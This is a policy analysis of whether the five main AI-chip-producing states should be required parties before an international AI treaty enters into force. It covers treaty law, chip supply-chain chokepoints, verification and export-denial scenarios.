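# Chip-producing states as required parties to an international AI agreement

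## How treaties enter into force and how AI chips are made

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would not bind any government when it was signed. Like most treaties, it would contain an entry-into-force condition, a clause that sets which states, or how many, must ratify it before it binds anyone. The production chain for AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, runs through a handful of places: Taiwan (whose standing to join treaties is a separate problem), the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The drafters could require the governments of all five to ratify the agreement before it takes effect, which would make each a required party.

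An agreement that limits AI training may have little effect if it does not cover the main chip factories. But if the agreement cannot enter into force until the five chip-producing states join, each of them can block it, and AI development continues while they deliberate. No AI agreement in force has such a condition.

### From signature to obligation

A government that signs a treaty declares its support for the text and, usually, its intention to join. Ratification comes later and is the state's formal acceptance of the treaty as binding. Governments usually ratify after their parliaments approve. A state is a party if it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. Any other state is a non-party, even if it has signed. States send their ratifications to a depositary, which is a state, organisation or official (often the UN Secretary-General) that keeps and counts them and notifies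 governments when the count meets the treaty's condition for entry into force.

States can take years to ratify a treaty after signing it. The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales of conventional weapons, opened for signature in 2013, and 25 of its 143 signatories have yet to ratify it, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. The centre, which maintains a database of 128 arms control agreements, sees domestic politics as the main obstacle, because someone at home has to be willing to accept the burden of the commitment.

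The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules for how treaties enter into force. (The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, though it treats much of the content as customary law.) Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in the way its own text specifies. Drafters can therefore require any number of ratifications, ratification by named states, or ratification by states that together hold some share of an industry. If the text contains no rule and the negotiators have not agreed on one separately, the treaty enters into force only once every state that took part in drawing it up and adopting it has consented to be bound. Article 24 also gives the final clauses legal effect from adoption, so a depositary can apply an entry-into-force condition before the treaty binds anyone.

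Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers the period between signature and entry into force. A signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is "not unduly delayed". Article 18 would give an AI agreement only weak protection. A signatory that rushed to sell chip-making machines abroad before the agreement took effect might breach it, but lawyers could dispute that for a long time. The duty would be weaker still if entry into force required ratification by states that nobody expected to ratify.

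Most of the case for required parties follows from Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. If fifty governments agree that inspectors must track every new AI chip from the factory door, but the factory is in a state that has not joined, neither its owner nor that state's government is obliged to comply. The parties can change their own conduct towards that state, for instance by restricting trade, but they cannot bind it to the agreement.

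### One chip, step by step

Nvidia, a California company, introduced the H100 data-centre chip in 2022. Newer chips exist, but the H100 is a convenient example because published draft agreements measure computing power in "H100-equivalents". It is made in six steps.

1. Design software turns Nvidia's description of what the circuit should do into a layout of some 80 billion transistors that a factory can print. Most of this software comes from firms based in the United States.
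2. Lithography projects the layout, layer by layer, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, much of which Japanese firms supply. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds EUV machines; coarser layers use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.
3. Fabrication turns the printed patterns into working circuits by etching the wafer and adding new material, over and over. This happens in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, and for the H100 the foundry belongs to TSMC of Taiwan.
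4. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, holds the data that the processor is working on and delivers it fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this trade.
5. Advanced packaging mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, so that they operate as one unit.
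6. Server assembly puts the finished units, typically eight at a time, into a machine with power supply, cooling and network links, and a data centre then connects hundreds or thousands of such machines.

Steps two and three take place in the same building. The Dutch machine operates in Taiwan, so the Netherlands controls the sale and upkeep of the equipment, while Taiwan controls the output. If a treaty drafter writes "the states that make the chips", the phrase covers several kinds of control.

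The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, says that only a couple of TSMC plants make most AI processors. It says China is trying to replicate each step of the supply chain but making slow progress. MIRI judges that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to a coalition, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. MIRI is promoting a treaty, however, and its claim would be much weaker for a coalition without China.

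### Why chips limit training

Training a large model means performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The time it takes depends on how many chips share the work:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

A state can copy software in an afternoon, but it cannot copy chips. If it has few of them, the only other term it can change is time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's most developed draft, built their limits on this relation. Their text bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. For comparison, they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. On their assumptions an H100 delivers roughly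 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which gives these times:

| H100-equivalents | Days to 10²² FLOP | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 |

Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their owner would need two years to reach the ban's training threshold and about eight to match DeepSeek-R1. With 10,000 chips, matching that model would take less than five days, but that many chips are hard to hide. One H100 draws about 700 watts, as much as an average American home, and satellite images usually reveal a data centre with 10,000 chips by its substations and waste heat. Chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years, so a state that couldn't get new ones would see its position weaken.

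The relation weakens over time because the FLOP needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold drop each year from better algorithms. If that rate held for three years, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10²², and the owner of those sixteen chips could train it in under a month. This is why their draft restricts AI research as well as hardware. An agreement that controlled only chips would provide a temporary delay, perhaps a few years, and its length would depend on a trend that nobody can forecast well.

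Controls on factories affect only new production, so chips already in use are a further difficulty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the low end is ten times the size of the cluster in the top row of the table. Ratification by chip-producing states could therefore give an agreement some control over future large-scale training, but it would do little about existing chips or already trained models.

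### Entry into force in existing AI texts

A drafter looking for a model clause can compare one signed convention, two MIRI drafts and a proposal addressed to middle powers. None of the four makes entry into force depend on ratification by a chip-producing state, whether the state is identified by name or by share of production.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that condition was met. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May.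 The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

Among the chip producers, the United States and Japan have signed but not ratified. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list. Neither is the Netherlands in its own name, although the EU declared that the convention will apply throughout its territory in matters within EU competence. The condition for entry into force does not require any of them to ratify. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and their four ratifications would be enough to reach the required number. This design is reasonable for a convention on rights and legal standards, because each new party adds something and no single absence defeats the purpose, but it would be a poor design for a treaty that has to stop chips from leaving a factory.

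The convention's slow progress also suggests that signing a treaty does not reliably lead to ratifying it. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly a signal. Governments get the reputational benefit when they sign. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules, and it would create a conference of the parties that could interpret the convention and oversee its implementation. If governments hesitate over a text this flexible, they will probably take longer over one that restricts a leading export industry.

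MIRI's two draft treaties both cover chip production. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article VI puts AI chip production under international monitoring, from the fabrication of processors and HBM through testing and packaging to assembly, and halts production wherever monitoring is not feasible. The later draft, by Scher and colleagues, keeps these provisions almost unchanged. Both drafts refer to the agreement's "entry into force", and the earlier one gives each party 120 days from that date to gather its larger chip clusters into declared facilities. But neither draft has a clause that determines when the agreement enters into force. Their closing articles cover amendment, review, duration and withdrawal.

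Both drafts give some states a special position, but only in running the agreement. In the earlier draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold fixed seats on a 15-member executive council. In the later one, the council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. These seats do not make entry into force depend on those states joining, though the later draft's commentary treats the participation of both the United States and China as essential to any agreement. Elsewhere, MIRI counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key players because of their place in the supply chain, but the drafts' operative clauses do not require either to join.

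The omission is probably an accident of early drafting. The texts are presented as illustrative, and the first draft says its authors are not well versed in international law. The omission would still matter, because under the default rule in Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, the agreement would enter into force only once every state that negotiated it had consented to be bound. If all five chip producers took part in the negotiations, each would be a required party, but so would every other participating state. If the United States and China negotiated alone, their two ratifications would be enough, and Article VI would initially have no authority over the Taiwanese foundries and South Korean memory plants that it mainly concerns. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by those two powers to attract nearly every other state. They may be right, but an entry-into-force condition exists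 so that the first parties need not rely on such a forecast.

The proposal for middle powers comes closest to a condition based on weight. It calls for states other than the superpowers to unite against the development of superintelligence and to press the superpowers into joining later, largely through trade restrictions. The agreement would take effect once its signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, members would carry no heavy burdens and would not yet antagonise anyone. The proposal argues that a group above this threshold would be large enough to put real pressure on a superpower, and that it could reach the threshold without a superpower's help.

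But GDP and population are poor proxies for control over chips. On rough current figures, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Canada, Brazil and India would together pass both tests, and the coalition would form without a leading-edge foundry, a maker of EUV machines or any of the three main HBM producers. The five chip-producing states would easily pass the GDP test, since the United States alone accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, but they would fail the population test because they have only about 7% of the world's people.

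## Working out which states an agreement needs

A drafter who chooses required parties by their control over chips has to go through the production chain and identify which government has authority over each supplier. The usual list is the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. *When the chips are down* (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, names the last four as the main producers outside China and the United States.

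An agreement needs the states that control a chokepoint, meaning a step in the chip supply chain held by so few suppliers that others cannot replace them within several years. A large market share alone does not make a state a required party. *Pax Silica*, an analysis of a US-led chip alliance by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the chain where one region has over 65% of the world market, and a treaty could not make every such region a required party.

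### Suppliers and replacement times

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates TSMC's share of the most advanced logic wafers at about 90%. These wafers are made with the 3 to 5 nanometre (nm) processes used for current AI processors; smaller numbers mean newer processes. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives memory market shares for the second quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecast in June 2025 that TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, would make up 72% of 2026 capacity and similar processes 28%. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan based on interviews with former US and Dutch officials, covers lithography.

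The replacement times are rough judgements of how long other firms would need to supply most of today's volume without the incumbents' help. Where the table gives no percentage, it lists only the leading firms.

| Step | Suppliers and latest share | States | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC about 90% (2025); Samsung and Intel are the main rivals | Taiwan; South Korea, United States | 3–6 years |
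| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | Netherlands, with German and US parts | 10 years or more |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML dominant; Nikon the only rival | Netherlands, Japan | 5–10 years |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (2026; rounded) | South Korea, United States | 3–5 years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's CoWoS 72%, similar processes 28% (2026 forecast) | Taiwan; United States and others | 1–3 years |
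| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States; Germany as Siemens's home | 5 years or more |
| Etch and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | 5 years or more |
| Photoresist and coating tools | Japanese firms, with Tokyo Electron leading in coating tools | Japan | 3–5 years |

The longest estimate, for EUV, is also the best supported. ASML began investing in the technology in the second half of the 1990s, and the first chips made with it reached customers only around 2019. Dylan cites development costs in the tens of billions of dollars. Canon of Japan is developing an alternative that stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but it has not yet made stamps that keep such fine detail through repeated use.

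Packaging is easier to replace. According to Epoch, TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. A newcomer would be slower than TSMC, but TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that Intel is preparing a rival process for volume production in time for customers' 2027 products. In memory, by contrast, Micron would have to multiply its output by five to six to replace the two South Korean firms.

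Market shares by company can mislead a treaty drafter because a company may have plants outside its home state. The OECD's *The chip landscape* maps capacity by location, with data to September 2025. Although Micron is American, the United States is not among the five largest locations for ordinary memory, because much of Micron's production is in Asia, including Taiwan and Japan. Taiwan and Japan have authority over the plants on their territory, even though the United States has authority over the company.

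Taiwan's lead also depends on the kind of chip. For all logic chips below 20 nm, the OECD puts Taiwan's capacity at 1.55 million wafers a month, against 0.84 million for the United States and 0.39 million for China. This lead is much smaller than the one at the leading edge, where TSMC has a 90% share.

### The scarcest step sets the output

A surplus of logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) does not make up for a shortage of HBM or packaging, so a group of states that works alone can make:

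finished chips per year = the smallest of its capacities for logic, HBM and packaging, each counted in finished chips

Suppose a state's foundries could supply 1,000,000 processors a year and its packaging lines could handle 400,000, but its memory plants could make only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 50,000. The state could finish only 50,000 chips a year, and another foundry would not increase that number.

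The main bottleneck in AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. It forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027 and that advanced logic will become tighter as new AI chips move to 3 nm. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment.

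Drafters should focus on the chip production steps that states outside the agreement could not rebuild, more than on the steps that are scarce this year. Packaging limited the whole industry's output in early 2025, but TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity that year.

### The blocking-set test

A blocking set is a group of states such that nobody can assemble a complete AI-chip production chain without at least one of them. If the parties form a blocking set, they can deny new chips to everyone else. A drafter can test a proposed list as follows:

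1. Define the chip. A processor of H100 class or better needs advanced logic and HBM, while a weaker chip may need neither.
2. Set the period for which the block has to hold, say five years.
3. For each production step, list the states with a working supplier, by plant location and by company headquarters.
4. Strike out the parties. If some step then has no supplier left, and outsiders could not create one within the period, the parties form a blocking set.
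5. If every step still has a supplier, calculate the outsiders' output from their smallest capacity. A few thousand chips a year may be tolerable.
6. Move the parties to the outsiders' side one at a time. If the block survives a state's move, denial does not depend on that state.

A blocking set has to fully control only one step, so the test can produce very small sets rather than a list of five states. For new plants that need EUV machines, the Netherlands is a blocking set by itself. So is the United States, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego. For HBM, South Korea and the United States together form a blocking set through SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

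A Dutch export ban would not remove the machines that ASML has already delivered and on which TSMC, Samsung and Intel depend, but it could end ASML's support for them. Dylan notes that ASML's engineers work alongside the machines in customers' plants and that some repairs take skill that people can only learn on the job. How quickly output would fall without that support is uncertain, because no plant that uses EUV has lost it.

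A memory ban would work faster, since every new processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but buyers can stockpile it. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch, before US controls ended those sales. That would be enough for nearly 900,000 processors at eight stacks each. A treaty that takes years to ratify would give buyers much more warning than those controls did.

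The result also depends on the chip chosen in step 1. DUV immersion machines can make chips down to 7 nm, including Nvidia's A100 of 2020, which companies used to train large models. An outsider that accepted much lower performance could combine such a processor with ordinary memory and need neither EUV nor HBM. The remaining lithography chokepoint would be DUV, which the Netherlands and Japan control only together. China's existing machines and its own tool industry already weaken their ability to cut off supply.

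### An agreement without Taiwan

Suppose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States ratify, Taiwan does not, and the four stop supplying non-parties. Taiwan and the other outsiders would have the following:

| Step | What the outsiders would still have |
|---|---|
| Design software | Installed copies, without updates or new licences |
| EUV lithography | Machines already in Taiwan; no new ones and no ASML support |
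| Fabrication | Most of TSMC's plants |
| HBM | Stocks, and whatever Micron's Taiwanese plants could make |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's lines and those of other Taiwanese firms |
| Photoresist | Stocks that would last for months rather than years |

HBM is the smallest entry. Even if all of Micron's output came from Taiwan, and Taiwan's government took over the plants, the outsiders would have no more than 18% of today's world supply. Their actual share would be lower, because Micron also produces elsewhere and is subject to US law. The outsiders could not build a full supply chain at anything near present volume, and their production would shrink as machines failed and photoresist ran out. The four could probably deny them chips without Taiwan's participation.

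They would have a harder time supplying themselves, though the shortage of logic chips would be less severe than TSMC's 90% share suggests. Epoch estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers in 2025, so TSMC's rivals made around 330,000. The four big AI designers used about 400,000. If the rivals devoted all their capacity to AI chips, they could in principle meet some four-fifths of that demand. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. But designers would need to adapt their chips to another firm's process, phone and PC makers would lose their supply, and packaging capacity outside Taiwan would be tight. The four designers would face some years of reduced output.

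South Korea's absence would be harder to handle than Taiwan's. Samsung makes advanced logic, produces a third of the world's HBM and runs its own advanced packaging lines, so South Korea could keep making complete AI chips with the equipment it already has. The other four could block new machines, software updates and materials, but this would not stop production on the day the treaty entered into force, whereas the HBM ban against Taiwan would take effect as soon as stocks ran down.

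### Germany, Singapore and other candidates

The case for adding Germany is stronger than its absence from most lists suggests. The German firm Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors that steer light in an EUV machine. Trumpf, also German, supplies the laser that strikes droplets of tin to produce that light, and Dylan says that only Cymer and Trumpf together can build the light source. Germany is therefore a blocking set for new EUV machines by itself, as the Netherlands and the United States each are.

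But if the Netherlands and the United States are already parties, Germany's ratification only adds a third safeguard to the two in place. Zeiss supplies the mirrors for EUV machines but cannot build a whole machine. A Germany outside the agreement would be dangerous only if it helped another state build the rest, which would take a decade or more. Siemens's design software adds little to the case for requiring Germany, because that business is based in the United States and falls under US law.

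Each additional required party also makes the agreement less likely to enter into force. If every required party had an independent 80% chance of ratifying within five years, the probability that all would ratify would be 51% with three parties, 33% with five and 26% with six. Allies tend to move together, so the loss from adding a sixth is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large for the sake of a third safeguard. The agreement could instead invite Germany as an ordinary party and ask it to license exports of EUV mirrors and lasers, so that entry into force would not depend on the German parliament.

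Singapore is a weaker candidate. It is among the nine largest locations for chip production, according to the OECD, but controls none of the steps in the table. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 with the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others, while Germany has not signed and Taiwan has only guest status. Elcano attributes Singapore's inclusion mainly to its role in finance and logistics.

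Ireland and Malaysia are less obvious candidates, but they have a better claim to at least some role. Intel runs an EUV plant in Ireland. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) cites a press report that, with TSMC's CoWoS lines full, some packaging work is going to Intel's operations in Malaysia. Neither state could block the supply chain, since customers could go elsewhere, but inspections that left out both would miss some chips.

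### Denying, counting and preventing a haven

So far the test covers only which states can deny chips to non-parties. An agreement may also need to count chips at the factory and to keep any producing state from becoming a haven, where production continues outside the rules for any buyer.

Controlling one production step is enough to deny chips, because the step with the smallest capacity limits output, but a count of chips leaves out whatever non-parties produce. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports a 2023 TrendForce estimate that Taiwan had 80% of EUV-based capacity. On that figure, inspectors without access to Taiwan would miss about four of every five advanced wafers, however many other governments had joined.

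*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chain is narrow enough to monitor. The OECD's data list only 48 plants that can make logic chips below 20 nm, and fewer can make current AI processors. Packaging lines may be an even better place to count chips, because CoWoS packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) plants work almost entirely for AI, while most advanced logic wafers go into other products. Inspectors could compare the number of processors leaving a packaging line with the number of HBM stacks that entered it. They would still have to track wafers from the foundry, because otherwise a company could send some to a packaging line they do not visit.

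That work requires access to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The Netherlands makes no AI chips, but inspectors could use ASML's delivery records to locate EUV plants. Meters inside the chips might reduce the need for factory access, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. Ansari argues that chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that.

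Preventing a haven is the most demanding of the three. MIRI's drafts would halt chip production wherever inspectors cannot monitor it. A non-party with working plants could then take over the customers, and it would earn more as the parties complied better. Taiwan and South Korea are the clearest risks because both already have the plants. An HBM ban would restrain Taiwan much more than South Korea. The United States has Intel's plants and most of the large customers. The Netherlands and Japan could instead become havens for tools and materials. ASML or Nikon could equip a new plant in any state that had stayed out, and Japanese firms could supply its photoresist.

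| Purpose | States it cannot do without | Helpful as ordinary parties |
|---|---|---|
| Denying H100-class chips to non-parties | South Korea and the United States (HBM); the Netherlands as a second lock, on new EUV plants | Taiwan, Japan, Germany |
| Denying weaker 7 nm chips as well | The Netherlands and Japan (DUV machines) | United States |
| Counting chips at the factory | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Netherlands, Ireland, Malaysia |
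| Preventing a haven for chips, tools or materials | All five | Germany, Ireland, Malaysia |

Only the last purpose is enough by itself to justify including all five states. A drafter who wanted to deny advanced chips and count new ones, but would leave tools and materials to ordinary export controls, could name only the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Whether to add Japan depends on whether the agreement has to stop 7 nm chips and prevent a trade in Japanese tools and materials, or can tolerate some of both so that one fewer parliament has to ratify it. If the agreement is only meant to deny H100-class chips, South Korea and the United States would be enough in theory, but they would be relying on a single production step, and buyers could stockpile before the ban began.

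## What chip-producing parties could withhold from states that stay out

A state that sees a ban coming can stockpile, as Chinese memory buyers did in December 2024, so denial may have little effect when an agreement enters into force. How soon it has an effect depends on what the parties withhold. Chips become outdated within a few years and a stock of memory runs out, but a lithography machine can print wafers for decades if someone maintains it.

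### How quickly each measure takes effect

The times in this table are rough judgements for a non-party that has its own chip plants and has prepared for the ban.

| What the parties withhold | What the non-party still has | Time until a serious effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of chips in other states | Data centres at home | Days |
| Finished AI chips | Installed chips | 1–3 years |
| HBM | Stockpiles and domestic memory | 1–2 years |
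| Spare parts and servicing | Installed machines and stored parts | 6 months to 2 years |
| New lithography machines | Existing plants | 5–10 years |

A cloud company can close a customer's account overnight, which could cut off a large amount of computing power. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from October 2026, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese users can access almost 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The United States has most of the control over this access, so Dutch or Japanese ratification would add little.

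A ban on finished chips stops a non-party's new purchases at once, but the non-party falls behind only as its installed chips become outdated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that stockpiling is a poor defence because each new generation soon makes the stored chips uncompetitive. That is true for a state that wants to stay at the frontier, but a state that only wants to exceed a treaty's fixed training limit can do so with old chips.

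US controls ended legal HBM sales to China around the end of 2024, and there is some evidence that they had a visible effect in less than two years. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Chinese firms had stockpiled enough HBM to last the next few years, but the stock seems to have run short sooner. Epoch AI judges HBM to be the binding constraint on Huawei's AI chip production, even after counting foreign stockpiles, slower substitutes and smuggled memory. In September 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised prices by 20–50%. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, links the increases to the cost of scarce memory.

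Withholding servicing might work even faster. DUV immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), though Chinese engineers may be able to do some of it without ASML.

A ban on new machines takes effect much more slowly because existing plants keep running. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a US think tank, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025. He estimates that China's current fleet could support only about a tenth of US AI chip production through 2035, even if it made nothing but AI chips. If imports continued at the same rate, China could nearly reach parity in about ten years. Most of the benefit of a machine ban would therefore come in the 2030s.

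### Estimating the delay

A non-party keeps its installed chips, loses some of them each year to age, and adds whatever it can make or smuggle:

non-party's stock next year = stock this year × (1 − share retired) + domestic output + smuggled chips

parties' stock next year = stock this year × growth factor

The delay is how much longer the non-party takes to reach a given stock than it would if it could buy freely.

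This example uses a non-party of about China's size at the end of 2026. Zakaria puts the US stock at upwards of 30 million H100-equivalents, which the example uses as the parties' total. China's stock is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the United States 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and China about 10%, so if the US share is 30 million, China's is about 4 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies about 2 million at the end of 2025, since it treats an estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly a third of China's total. The example uses 3 million.

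Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock above 15 million at the start of that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which means that about 10 million were added. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, about 25 million more would be added in 2026. Applying 4% to that total, rather than to Nvidia's share alone, gives 1 million. The calculation here starts the non-party's domestic output at 1 million and doubles it every year, which is generous to the non-party. It also assumes that the non-party retires a fifth of its chips annually and, for now, that no smuggled chips arrive.

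| Years of denial | Non-party's stock (millions) | Parties' stock at 2.5-fold growth (millions) | Parties' lead | Lead if the parties stay at 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 3.4 | 75 | 22 times | 8.8 times |
| 2 | 4.7 | 188 | 40 times | 6.4 times |
| 3 | 7.8 | 469 | 60 times | 3.9 times |

If the non-party could have bought chips freely and grown its stock at the same 2.5-fold rate, it would have reached 7.5 million chips after one year. Under the ban it takes almost three years, a delay of about two. Smuggling 500,000 chips a year would shorten the delay somewhat, raising the third-year stock from 7.8 to 9.0 million.

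The parties' growth affects their lead far more than smuggling does. A 2.5-fold rise every year would soon run into limits on electricity and money. If their stock grew by only half each year, their lead would stay around 13 or 14 times. An agreement to slow AI development might also stop the parties from building more, and then the non-party would steadily catch up (last column). The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled, but less than four times as much if it sold China Nvidia's B30A chip. That comparison assumes that US companies keep buying as fast as they can.

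An export ban also would not stop a large non-party from using the chips it already has. If China used 1% of its 3 million H100-equivalents for one training run, it would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about nine hours. The ban would be much more effective against a state without a chip industry, which could not make its own replacements. After three years, such a state would have only about half its chips left, all of them outdated. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent such a rule, and they would have good reason to join the agreement.

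### Trade clauses in the AI drafts

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, parties could not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. The agency would set the safeguards and check whether states follow them. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states without international safeguards. A state that came into compliance could regain access. The rule would not affect ordinary electronics, since AI chips of this class make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

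Belfield's scheme has four phases, the last of which is denial. The first three are a registry of chips, a record of who holds each one with random audits, and security features on the chips themselves. Belfield argues that only a small group needs to participate actively, and he lists the same five places usually named as chip producers. He expects them to enforce the scheme because each would lose business and security to a "compute haven" that offered chips without rules. This is plausible for the Netherlands or Japan, but less certain for a producer that could become the haven itself.

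MIRI's Article VI allows parties to sell AI chips and the machines that make them only to other parties. Chip sales between parties are presumed approved, but sales of manufacturing equipment are not. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website explain that chips last only a few years, while a factory can go on producing them for much longer. The drafters worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry with imported machines, and then withdraw.

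The concern also applies to entry into force, because a state that can obtain equipment as soon as it ratifies may ratify to get the equipment. A cautious drafter would have equipment released in stages, after inspectors have seen a new party's plants. MIRI's notes let non-parties rent monitored chips inside party states, but suggest that the parties could end that too and even block access to finished AI models. Scher and colleagues also list sanctions and visa bans, and provide for disrupting dangerous projects if trade pressure fails.

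The middle-power proposal would impose export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. Penalties would then escalate to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. If the coalition formed without the chip producers, it would have few chips to withhold and would have to rely mainly on import restrictions. These restrictions could cost US AI companies substantial revenue, since members would make up at least a fifth of the world economy, but they would not slow anyone's chip production.

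### What happened under the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. The parties also banned imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell from the finished goods which ones had been made with CFCs. A ban on AI services from non-parties would have a similar problem, because a translation or a piece of software does not show which chips produced it.

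Article 4 also had an exception that let a non-party keep trading if the parties found that it was complying fully and it had supplied the data to prove it. The treaty therefore put more pressure on states to comply than to formally join.

Every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. South Korea, an exporter with much to lose from trade restrictions, joined in 1992. But the trade rules do not fully explain why states joined. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Replacement chemicals were also becoming available, so states could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, whereas there may be no comparable substitute for large-scale AI training.

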